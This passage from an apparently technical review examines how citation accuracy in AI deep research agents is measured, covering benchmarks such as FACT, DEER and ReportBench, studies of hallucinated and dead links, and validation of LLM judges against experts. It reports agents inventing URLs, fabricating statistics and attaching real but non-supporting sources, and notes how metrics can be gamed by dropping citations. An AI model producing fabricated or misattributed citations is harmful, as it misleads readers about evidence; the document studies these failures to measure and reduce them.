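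Reading whole pages avoids this but costs more. In tests for *DEER*, GPT-5-mini reached an F1 score of 91.6 when it read whole pages, at $3.46 per thousand claims. When it read only the passages that a search program ranked as most relevant, the cost fell to $0.95 and the score to 87.3. *DEER* uses the cheaper method. Both tests checked up to 20 claims against the same page at once, which was cheaper and, perhaps surprisingly, more accurate than checking them one by one.

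Hirsch and colleagues have annotators compare each sentence of the report with the planner's outline, the researchers' notes and a list of the addresses that the system verified, but not with the web page itself. This can show whether the final writer distorted the notes, but a sentence can match a note even if the note is wrong about the page.

### Judging support

Liu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if a reader would agree with the sentence "According to the cited pages, ..." followed by the claim. Annotators also marked whether each citation on its own gave full, partial or no support.

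Partial support matters because one claim may need several sources. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with a citation for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do. The judge in *Dr.Credit* therefore assesses each source alone and then all of them together. In FACT, the citation check of DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues allow only "support" or "not support" for each pair of claim and source, so a strict judge could reject both cycling citations.

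The judge's instructions also need to specify how closely the page must match the claim. *DEER* requires the source to contain the core facts clearly and directly, but not in the same words. For example, a source that reports a solar cell with 46.2% efficiency supports the claim that such cells exceed 45%. *Dr.Credit* also instructs the judge not to use outside knowledge. Otherwise, the judge might use that knowledge to accept a citation to a page that doesn't mention the claim.

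### Citation precision and citation recall

Citation precision is the share of attached citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by the sources cited for them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all claims needing a source}}.$$

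Liu and colleagues combine citation recall and precision into a harmonic mean called citation $F_1$, which is high only when both are high. An agent could get high recall by citing a huge number of sources after every sentence, but its precision would be very low. If an agent makes fifty claims and attaches one good citation, it has perfect precision and a recall of 2%.

Both definitions require full support for recall, but graders differ on whether a partly supporting citation counts toward precision. Liu and colleagues count such a citation only if the claim's citations together fully support the claim and none does so alone. The two cycling citations therefore count, but if the cholesterol citation were missing, the other one would not. Hwang and colleagues always count partial support, so the remaining citation would still count toward precision on their benchmark.

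Suppose a report makes 40 claims that need a source. It gives citations for 30 of them, and these fully support 24 claims. Some claims have more than one citation, which makes 45 claim-source pairs, of which 36 hold. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{24}{40} = 60\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{36}{45} = 80\%.$$

A reader who sees only the 80% precision may think that four fifths of the report is well sourced, although 16 of the 40 claims lack full support and 10 of those have no citation. Counting claims instead of citations still gives 80% (24 of 30) if the grader ignores the uncited claims. If the agent deletes the nine bad citations, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 60%. If it then adds 40 uncited claims, recall falls to 30% and precision stays at 100%.

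### What FACT counts

FACT starts with a judge that extracts claims along with the addresses cited for them. If several claims with the same address state exactly the same fact, it keeps only one. Gemini 2.5 Flash does the extraction and also judges support. If $u_t$ is the number of remaining pairs for task $t$ and $s_t$ the number that hold, the two metrics over $n$ tasks are

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \frac{s_t}{u_t}, \qquad \text{effective citations} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t.$$

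A report without any citations gets an accuracy of zero.

For the report with 40 claims, citation accuracy is 80% and the number of effective citations is 36, if no pairs are duplicates. Neither number depends on the 10 uncited claims, but uncited claims can make up a large share of a report. Li and colleagues found an average of 88 cited statements and 39 uncited ones in reports from OpenAI's agent, even after leaving out common knowledge.

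The number of effective citations gives some idea of how much sourced material a report contains, but it counts each pairing of a claim with a source. The 36 effective citations in the example support only 24 claims. Adding another good source for one of those claims would raise the count to 37 without increasing the number of supported claims. Longer reports also have more room for citations. In the original results, Gemini's deep research tool averaged 111 effective citations and OpenAI's averaged 41.

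Citation accuracy gives every task the same weight. If one report's only citation supports its claim, and 40 of another report's 80 citations support theirs, the average is 75%. Pooling all the citations would give 51% (41 of 81), so comparing this figure with another benchmark's requires knowing whether that benchmark also averages over reports.

### DEER: tracing claims without a citation

*DEER* tries to find the source of an uncited claim before deciding it has none. A model sorts all claims into six types. Type A has its own citation. Types B and C have no citation of their own but depend on a cited statement in the same section or an earlier one. Type D repeats something from the report, type E needs no citation, and type F needs one but has no source the model can trace.

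In one of the paper's examples, a report says that multi-junction solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories, and cites a source. The next sentence attributes the gain to layers of different semiconductor materials. It has no citation but continues the same point, so the software checks it against the same source. A later sentence says the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. No earlier citation covers this claim, so it is type F.

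*DEER* calls this back-tracking. In symbols, the sources to check for a sentence $s_i$ are

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k),$$

where $C(s)$ is the set of citations attached to sentence $s$, and $R(s_i)$ the set of earlier sentences on which $s_i$ depends. In the reports examined, 62.5% of the claims of types A to C had their own citation. With back-tracking, the check covered about 91% of them.

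The model sometimes traces a claim to the wrong citation, which can make a well-sourced claim look unsupported. A baseless claim will rarely pass because of this error, since the judge still has to find support on the cited page. Collecting every citation near the claim would miss fewer of the right sources, but the judge would have to read many irrelevant pages.

*DEER* defines "claim factuality" as the share of claims of types A to C that their sources support. Suppose that back-tracking finds sources for 8 of the 10 uncited claims in the example, and that these sources support 6 of them. Claim factuality is then 30 out of 38, or 79%. The 2 claims without any source aren't counted, so the hurricane claim wouldn't lower this score either. It would lower a separate score, evidence coverage, which is the share of all claims that belong to types A to C. But adding a summary can also lower that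 score, because summaries consist of claims that need no source.

### ReportBench: comparison with published surveys

ReportBench, built at ByteDance, checks whether an agent found the right literature and cited it correctly. Li and colleagues took 100 peer-reviewed survey papers and had a language model write, for each one, a question to which the survey would be the ideal answer. Each question includes a cut-off date to keep the agent from using later work. Some models found the survey despite the date, so the researchers added an instruction not to cite it.

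Li and colleagues then compare the academic papers that the agent cites with the survey's own reference list. Precision is the share of the agent's references that appear in the survey, and recall is the share of the survey's references that the agent found. Neither measure involves reading the report's claims, so a report could misrepresent every paper on the list and still score perfectly on both.

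These surveys have 153 references on average, while OpenAI's agent cited about 10 works per report. Its recall was 3.3%, and would have been under 7% even if all 10 works were in the survey. Li and colleagues therefore treat recall as secondary. Precision is easier to interpret, but it falls when an agent cites a relevant paper that is missing from the survey.

For cited statements, a model finds the passage on the cited page that is closest in meaning, then decides whether it is consistent with the statement. A statement fails if its link is dead. Li and colleagues check whether uncited statements are true by having two Gemini models with web access give three verdicts each and taking the majority. Using six verdicts reduces the effect of a single wrong answer, but two models from the same company may well make the same mistake.

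OpenAI's agent scored 96% on uncited statements and 79% on cited ones. A true statement with the wrong link fails the check for cited statements, whereas an uncited statement can pass if the models find support anywhere on the web. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the agent's uncited statements are more reliable.

### Similar names for different measures

Papers use these names differently, so readers should check each score's denominator before comparing scores. For example, the survey by Hwang and colleagues lists DeepResearch Bench among the benchmarks that measure citation recall, although neither of FACT's metrics takes uncited claims into account.

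| Source | Name of the score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Citation precision | Share of citations that support their sentence |
| Du and colleagues | Citation accuracy | Share of claim-source pairs that hold, averaged over tasks |
| Onweller and colleagues | Fact Check | Share of claim-source pairs that hold |
| *DEER* | Claim factuality | Share of claims with a traceable source that the source supports |
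| Li and colleagues | Match rate | Share of cited statements that agree with their source |
| Li and colleagues | Precision | Share of cited works that also appear in the survey |

### A supported claim can still be false

GopherCite's answer about Red Bull was false even though its quote was genuine. A source can also be out of date. Suppose an agent tells a homeowner that a rebate will cover part of the cost of a heat pump, and cites a page on the utility's website that says so. If the utility hasn't updated the page since the rebate ended, the citation is correct but the claim is false.

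*Dr.Credit* instructs its judge to ignore the source's authority. This keeps the judge's task simple, but the source's reliability then needs a separate check. *DEER* scores reliability separately, treating academic journals, official statistics and authoritative institutions as reliable, and personal blogs, social media posts and unverified forums as unreliable. The utility's website would probably count as reliable, since the score depends on the site and not the age of the page.

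*DEER* also rewards reports that spread citations evenly over many sources. This discourages an agent from relying on a single page, but it doesn't show that the sources are independent. If a publisher announces that it gained 40,000 followers and five news sites repeat this, a report that cites each site once gets full marks for diversity, even though all five supporting citations depend on the publisher's word.

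These checks also share GopherCite's weakness with selective evidence, since the judge opens only the pages that the agent cited. A grader would have to search for contrary evidence to find the studies that the agent left out.

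## Which citation errors have been found, and where they arise

A citation can be wrong in several ways, and a single accuracy score doesn't show which errors occurred. Suppose the Fediverse report states that a newspaper gained 40,000 followers in a month. Any of these five errors could affect that sentence.

| Error | Example | What a grader needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated link | The agent invented the address | A request to the address, and a web archive |
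| Dead link | The page existed, but the newspaper has removed it | A request to the address, and a web archive |
| Unsupported claim | The page opens but contains no follower count | The text of the page |
| Missing citation | The sentence has no link, and no nearby link covers it | The rest of the report |
| Misattributed figure | The 40,000 on the page is another newspaper's follower count | The text of the page, and attention to what the number describes |

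Some errors begin while the agent is reading and others while it is writing. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates failures to fetch a page, such as a dead link or a CAPTCHA, from failures to combine what the agent found. For example, an agent with incomplete evidence may fill the gap from the model's memory, often because the requested format needs something there.

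### Links that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked the links in reports that Du and colleagues collected for DeepResearch Bench. Their software requests each address and, if the request fails, looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If it finds one, the link counts as stale, meaning that the page existed and has since gone offline. Otherwise, the link counts as hallucinated.

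The paper reports 53,090 links in total, which seems to cover every system in the collection. The ten systems it analyses account for 23,269 of them. Rao and colleagues left out the others because their data was missing or odd. For three of the excluded systems, including one from Nvidia, every link was classified as hallucinated. The researchers took this as a sign that these systems hadn't really searched the web, but a fault in the stored data seems just as likely.

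Two of the ten systems are deep research agents. The other eight are search-augmented models, which are chatbots that answer with the help of a web search. These are six of the ten:

| System | Links | Failed | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
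| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |

The pooled links from the two research agents had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often. But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the pooled links, so the 10.7% mostly reflects one product. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than both the search-augmented average and all four of OpenAI's own search models, while Google's agent had nearly three times the rate of the same model with ordinary search. Opposite results from only two products can't tell us much about research agents in general.

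The researchers suggest that Gemini's agent may combine parts of URLs it has seen into a plausible new one, while OpenAI's agent may be limited to citing pages it has opened. Nobody outside the companies can check either explanation. Developers can prevent a system from inventing sources, as WebGPT showed by citing only pages it had quoted.

Four of OpenAI's search models had no stale links, and Rao and colleagues infer that these models fabricated every link that failed. That would be surprising, because real pages often go offline and the four models had roughly 110 failed links between them. The form of the addresses might explain the result instead, since an extra tag at the end of a real address could stop the archive lookup from finding a match.

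A separate test covered 168,021 links from three newer search-augmented models as they answered ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions that experts wrote in 32 fields. Of these links, 8.2% failed, and the rate by field ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest range, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where sites often move or replace pages as guidelines change. The researchers took the links from the search tools' output, so the answers may not have cited all of them.

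### Are the rates lower bounds?

Several weaknesses in Rao and colleagues' method inflate the hallucination rates they report, so their claim that these rates are conservative lower bounds is hard to accept.

The method's biggest weakness is probably its reliance on the Wayback Machine, which hasn't saved every page. If an agent cites a local newspaper article that was never archived, and the newspaper then takes it down, the method counts a real page as hallucinated. The researchers concede this in a footnote, but in the main text they argue that gaps in the archive make their estimate of hallucinated links too low, because an invented link could pass for a stale one. That would require the invented address to match an archived page by coincidence, which must be rare.

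The delay between writing and checking makes this worse. Du and colleagues collected the reports in the first half of 2025, and the link study came out in 2026. Some links that worked when the agent cited them will have stopped working since, and the study counts those without an archived copy as invented. Half of the tasks are in Chinese, and the archive doesn't cover all languages equally well.

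The method also counts some live pages as dead. It treats a link as failed if the server returns almost any error code or the connection breaks. Rao and colleagues later opened a sample of problem links from ExpertQA in a real browser. Working sites loaded for 52% of the links where the connection had broken and 99% of those that had returned code 429, which a server sends when it receives too many requests. Most of the 429 codes came from Reddit, which the DeepResearch Bench reports rarely cite, so broken connections probably matter more than 429 codes in those reports.

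Other weaknesses do push the rates down. Sites use code 403 to turn away automated visitors, so the method doesn't count links that return it as failures. In the browser test, 99.7% of these links led to a running site, but most ended at a paywall or a bot check. A site may well show the same bot check for an address that never existed, so invented links to academic publishers could go unnoticed. An invented address can also redirect to the site's home page and pass as live.

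Rao and colleagues don't measure the net effect of these errors, so the 13.3% and 3.5% are best read as estimates that could be too high or too low. The gap between the two agents is more reliable, because most of these weaknesses affect both. Gemini's agent might cite more obscure pages, since it gives 113 links per report compared with 41 for OpenAI's, but that difference would have to be large to explain a gap of nearly 10 points.

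### Giving the model a link checker

Software can easily find broken links, unlike most citation errors. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program, urlhealth, that tests a web address and labels it as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. They let three search-augmented models call the program while answering 435 ExpertQA questions, so that the models could replace bad links before finishing.

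The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-5.1 figure isn't fully consistent with the paper's table of outcomes, which lists 1.8% of that model's links as probably hallucinated. The status of between 10% and 20% of the links remained unknown, mostly because of paywalls and blocks on automated traffic.

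Access to the checker wasn't enough to eliminate hallucinated links. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5 nano called the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, its answers still contained 48 hallucinated links.

The experiment measured whether the final links open, but not whether the pages support the claims. A model that must replace a dead link could choose a working page on the same topic that doesn't support the claim. This error is harder to notice than a dead link because the reader has to read the page to find it. The experiment also didn't include a deep research agent, which would have far more links to check in each answer.

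### Over a hundred supported citations and twenty dead links

Gemini's deep research tool, with the highest rate of hallucinated links, also had the most supported citations in DeepResearch Bench. These are the scores that Du and colleagues measured with FACT, their citation check:

| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
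| OpenAI deep research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |

With 113 links per report and a failure rate of 18.5%, a typical Gemini report has about 21 links that don't open. It can still have 111 supported citations, because FACT counts pairs of claims and links, while Rao and colleagues count links. For example, if the Fediverse report cites one explainer for three claims about a protocol, FACT can count three supported citations, while Rao and colleagues count one link.

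Combining the two sets of numbers gives a rough estimate of how many failures come from dead links. If 111 pairs are supported and the accuracy is 81.4%, each report has about 137 pairs, of which about 26 fail. These figures are approximate because FACT averages accuracy over reports. If each dead link carries one claim and FACT counts an unopened page as a failure, dead links account for 21 of the 26 failures, and about 96% of the claims with working links are supported. If FACT instead leaves unopened pages out, all 26 failures are on pages that open. The number of failures due to dead links is probably somewhere between 0 and 21, especially since some links will have died after FACT ran.

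The same calculation for OpenAI's agent gives about 52 pairs per report, of which 11 or 12 fail, but only about 4 dead links. Even if FACT counted every dead link as a failure, most of the failed citations would point to working pages that don't support the claim. The two agents may therefore have quite different problems despite their similar citation accuracy, and a link checker could raise Gemini's score a lot but OpenAI's much less.

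### Newer models: working links, unsupported claims

The agents in both studies date from 2025. Onweller and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. They ran the models in their own research agent, so their results don't directly show how the commercial products perform.

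For the 11 closed models, 94% to 100% of links worked, and 81% to 96% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of the claim-source pairs passed the fact check. GPT-5.4 had no broken links, but only 48% of its pairs passed. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 77%, compared with 54% for the newer Opus 4.6. A reader who clicks on a few links and finds relevant pages would therefore learn little about whether those pages support the claims.

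The researchers then varied the number of tool calls, such as searches or page openings, that the agent could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's pairs that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more material to combine is more likely to mix up which source contained what.

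That's plausible, but the paper's counting rules may exaggerate both the low scores and the decline. A pair fails when the judge is uncertain. Each citation is also assumed to cover the uncited sentences before it, which can penalize long passages, and an agent that searches more may write more of them. The samples may also be small. The paper mentions 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% look like fractions of 30. Still, GPT-5.4's 62-point drop is hard to explain by counting rules alone.

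Other work from 2026 also found weak citations. Rao and colleagues report that the best research agent scored 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity.

### Testing each agent against its own input

A finished report doesn't show which step caused a failed citation. Hirsch and colleagues could identify the step in three open-source systems because they had logs of what every agent received and wrote. Two of the systems, AI-Q and MS-Agent, give much of the work to cheaper models. The third, TrajectoryKit, uses one small open-weights model, gpt-oss-20b, for everything.

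The method compares a sentence with the input of the agent that wrote it. A judge, GPT-5 mini, works through the following steps and stops at the first error:

1. The judge looks for passages in the input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.
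3. It looks for a citation on the sentence itself. If there is none, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations also appear on the sentence. If these don't support the sentence, the error is insufficient citations.

In one example from AI-Q, a researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings. The orchestrator repeated the point but dropped the link, so the output had no citation for it.

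A hallucination in this sense can be true. In another report, the orchestrator made claims about Japanese shoppers that weren't in any of its notes, but the study it cited discusses some of those claims. The model may have already known about the subject. This still counts as an error, because an agent that writes from memory and then adds a likely source will sometimes be wrong about what the source contains.

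Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to 10 sentences per agent on each of 20 English tasks from DeepResearch Bench, which gave 110 to 200 items for each role. The table shows the share of items with a mistake.

| Role | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracted snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
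| Planner | 22.0% | no such role | no such role |
| Reporter | no such role | 61.6% | no such role |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents make few mistakes when they copy or summarise a single page. MS-Agent's searcher summarises one page at a time and almost never makes a mistake, even though it runs on GPT-5 nano. AI-Q uses summaries from a commercial search service, which combine all the pages returned for a query, and 62% of the sentences sampled from these summaries contain a mistake. TrajectoryKit also summarises one page at a time but has a higher error rate than MS-Agent, which suggests that its model is weaker.

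The kinds of mistakes also differ by role. In AI-Q, 79% of the researcher's mistakes are hallucinations, against 31% of the orchestrator's. None of the MS-Agent orchestrator's sampled mistakes are hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the orchestrators run on stronger models. They point to TrajectoryKit, where the same model does everything and most mistakes at every stage are hallucinations. But they didn't try different models in the same role, so this remains a guess.

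To test the judge, four graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two of them labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The judge's label matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences. With a sample of 50, the true figure could easily be 65% or 87%, and nobody tested the judge on the other two systems. The large differences in the table are probably real, but a gap of five or ten points is weak evidence of a real difference.

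### Which agent caused the errors in the final report

Many mistakes in an agent's notes never reach the reader because the orchestrator doesn't use every note, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors back from the finished reports. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each sentence that failed, they checked whether the agent that wrote it had introduced the error. If it had followed its input faithfully, they checked the agent that supplied that input, and so on back to the original page.

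In AI-Q, the method traced 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher, even though the researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often. The orchestrator may leave out many of the researcher's bad sentences, but the order of the tests also matters. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and never checks the researcher. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors for which the orchestrator made at least one mistake, and fixing the orchestrator might leave many of those sentences with a mistake from an earlier stage.

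About 70% of the mistakes by AI-Q's orchestrator concern citations, and the rest are hallucinations. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator caused 52.6% of the final errors and the reporter caused the rest. Some MS-Agent reports cite the internal code numbers of the reporter's notes, which mean nothing to a reader. A program could convert these codes to links, so the 28.5% recall is partly due to a formatting fault.

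The problem is much more serious in TrajectoryKit, where 95% of final errors are hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invents a precise statistic and cites a source that doesn't contain it. Yet its RACE score for report quality is competitive with MS-Agent's, so anyone choosing between systems by RACE alone would miss that TrajectoryKit's sources rarely support its claims.

The logs also show how an error can come to look more credible as it passes from one step to the next. In one AI-Q run, a search summary contained the claim that a new US Space Force office had committed to sharing tracking data through joint databases. None of the retrieved pages supported this. The researcher repeated the claim and attached links to real articles about the office, and the orchestrator summarised the note accurately and kept the links. The resulting sentence is measured and has three working links to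 relevant articles, but none of them supports the claim about the databases.

In another run, the researcher invented commands for Google's cloud software and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator shortened this to a vague statement about scheduling, which is harder to disprove because the report no longer mentions commands that a reader could look up.

### Two repairs for AI-Q

These findings led Hirsch and colleagues to try two simple changes to AI-Q. One added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. The other replaced the researcher's notes, the least reliable part of the system, with the extracted snippets, the most reliable part. They tested each change separately on all 50 English tasks.

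| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |
| With snippets in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points without lowering the quality score. But each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. All versions answered the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might give a clearer result, but the paper doesn't include one. The rise in precision with snippets is somewhat more convincing, at 6.5 points with standard errors of 2 to 3.

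The instruction did change the kinds of mistakes the orchestrator made. Uncited output fell from 48% of its errors to 13%. Citation-related errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation mistakes now make up more of the total. This may be because the orchestrator now sometimes adds the wrong citation where it used to add none.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

One of AI-Q's researcher agents collected figures from several documents on how much pension funds invest in infrastructure, but its note cited only an OECD report that doesn't support the figures. The agent had lost track of where the numbers came from rather than inventing them, and the orchestrator copied both the numbers and the wrong citation into the report.

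Errors like this may be common wherever agents handle many numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that run experiments and write papers about them, so the sources were files of results instead of web pages. In the benchmark it used, nine agents each attempted 15 research problems, and an LLM judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

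An automatic check that only looks for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also scores how well the surrounding text identifies the result, and compares that score with the scores of nearby decoy numbers. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%). But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and people could trace most of the rest too, so a number that fails such a check needs a closer look and shouldn't be counted as false. An LLM given the same evidence confirmed more of the correct numbers than the program did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

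The four-in-five figure may not hold for reports based on web pages, where the agent has fewer numbers to confuse and no experiment of its own to misreport. But the simple check has the same weakness on these reports. If a page gives 40,000 as another newspaper's follower count, a program that searches for "40,000" will approve the citation in the Fediverse report. An LLM judge can make the same mistake if it skims the page or sees only a short excerpt.

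### False citations in published work

These errors also reach professional reports. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* covers an investigation by GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. GPTZero examined a KPMG report on agentic AI and concluded that only 5 of its 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. The other citations included made-up sources, garbled titles and wrong authors.

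GPTZero blames AI because of the pattern of the errors, such as topics listed as authors and consistently paraphrased titles. This is reasonable evidence, though the company has a commercial interest in finding such cases. TechRadar doesn't name the tool that produced the report or include a reply from KPMG. The citations could have come from a deep research agent, or from a chatbot that wrote references without searching the web, a method known to produce many more fabrications.

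Academic papers also contain hallucinated references. Rao and colleagues cite an audit of 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology, which found such references in 295 of them. The share rose from 0.28% of papers in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, even though reviewers had read every paper. They also cite a survey in which 87% of researchers claimed to always verify AI-generated citations, but 42% admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

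## Testing the automatic grader against experts

Almost all the scores in the previous sections come from LLM judges, which make mistakes. A developer can find out how far to trust a judge by comparing it with experts. At least two experts rate each report or claim in a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The developer then measures how often the experts agree with one another and how often the judge agrees with them.

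The judge's rate of agreement with specialists means little unless we also know how often specialists agree with each other. A judge that agrees with a specialist on only 60% of comparisons may be doing about as well as anyone could if two specialists agree no more often than that.

### Systems, reports and criteria

The judge can be compared with experts on systems, single reports or single criteria. On systems, they agree if they rank the agents in the same order after averaging over many tasks. On single reports, they agree if they prefer the same one of two reports on a topic, such as the Fediverse. On single criteria, they agree if they reach the same verdict on whether a report meets a criterion, such as naming a publisher that has tried one of the protocols.

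A judge can rank systems accurately but still score individual reports badly. The ranking is usually the easiest to get right because errors on single reports partly cancel out when scores are averaged. An accurate ranking is enough for someone choosing a product, but training rewards individual rollouts, so it needs a judge that scores individual reports accurately.

Two statistics come up repeatedly. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same label, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

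$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. Suppose experts find that 80% of a report's claims have support. A judge that approves every claim without reading it agrees with them 80% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the number of pairs that both put in the same order, subtracting the number they put in opposite orders, and dividing by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones −1, and unrelated ones about 0. (The studies below use a variant that adjusts for ties.)

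### Experts who agree on about half of their preferences

Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested the automatic grader of ScholarQA-CS2, their benchmark of computer science questions. They hired five experts, four of them with PhDs, and showed them three reports at a time from six systems. The experts gave gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preferences, with ties allowed, and took 45 to 50 minutes for each set of three. The study covered 200 questions, with two experts for each, and yielded 600 pairs of reports.

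The two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs. This is somewhat further above chance than it sounds, because they could choose either report or a tie, and a tie against a preference counted as disagreement. According to a footnote, giving half credit in such cases raises the figure to 82.9%. That can't be right, since half credit could add at most 22.5 points.

The judge's overall score agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, which Hwang and colleagues describe as similar to the agreement among the experts. But on the pairs where both experts agreed, which should be the clearest cases, the judge matched them only 62.4% of the time. Changing the judge made little difference, as six runs with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI gave overall agreement between 51.5% and 57.1%.

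The judge did better at ranking systems, with a tau of 0.40, than at ranking single reports, with 0.25. The two final rankings of the systems show where it went wrong:

| System | Experts' rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA, small fine-tuned version | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI deep research | 3 | 5 |
| Storm | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Of the 15 pairs of systems, the judge put 11 in the experts' order and reversed 4. Three of the four reversals involve Elicit, a commercial research assistant. Without Elicit, the tau for systems rises to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues converted all the reports to one format to hide which system wrote each one. They suspect this made Elicit's reports look worse to the experts than they do in Elicit's own product.

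Agreement also depends on which systems are in the test. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the best and the worst system, the experts agreed with each other on 73.1% of pairs and the judge agreed with them on 83.7%. With the top two systems, these figures were 55.3% and 43.4%. A developer could therefore make a judge look excellent by testing it on one strong agent and one weak one. Results for close pairs are more relevant to choosing between two good agents, and the judge's 43.4% agreement with experts there is discouraging.

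### RACE and the problem with four agents

Du and colleagues tested RACE, the method that scores each report against a reference, on 50 Chinese tasks with reports from four agents. Three experts scored the reports on each task. More than 70 experts with master's degrees took part. Each handled at most three tasks, and they spent 225 hours in total.

Du and colleagues note that RACE agreed with the experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports, while the experts agreed with one another on only 68.4%. However, they describe comparing RACE with the average of three experts' scores, which is less noisy than any one expert's opinion and therefore easier to match. The lead is also only three percentage points on 300 pairs, which could easily be chance.

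Across the four agents, the average RACE scores and the average expert scores had a correlation of 0.995, but almost any sensible judge will get a correlation close to 1 with just four agents of clearly different quality. The same judge with a simple prompt asking for a score reached 0.989, even though it agreed with the experts on only 58.9% of pairs. The pairwise figures are a much better test of RACE, and they show a real advantage over the simple prompt.

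Du and colleagues also computed the correlation within each task. They first dropped 13 of the 50 tasks because the experts' scores were too inconsistent to tell the four reports apart reliably. The average correlation on the remaining 37 was 0.60. The dropped tasks are probably among the hardest to grade, so the average for all 50 would likely be lower.

### How good could a judge be?

Agreement among experts isn't an upper limit for the judge. Suppose each expert independently gives the majority view with probability $c$, and there are no ties. Two experts then agree with probability

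$$c^2 + (1-c)^2.$$

If $c$ is 0.7, two experts would agree with each other 58% of the time. A judge that always gave the majority view would agree with a single expert 70% of the time, which is 12 points higher.

In a small test in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared 10 pairs of reports written by automated research agents. The experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The automatic judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and matched the majority of experts on 8 of the 10 pairs. With so few pairs, the 68% has a confidence interval of 54% to 80%. Still, the test shows how a judge can agree with experts more than they agree with one another without having any information they lack.

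### Agreement on single criteria

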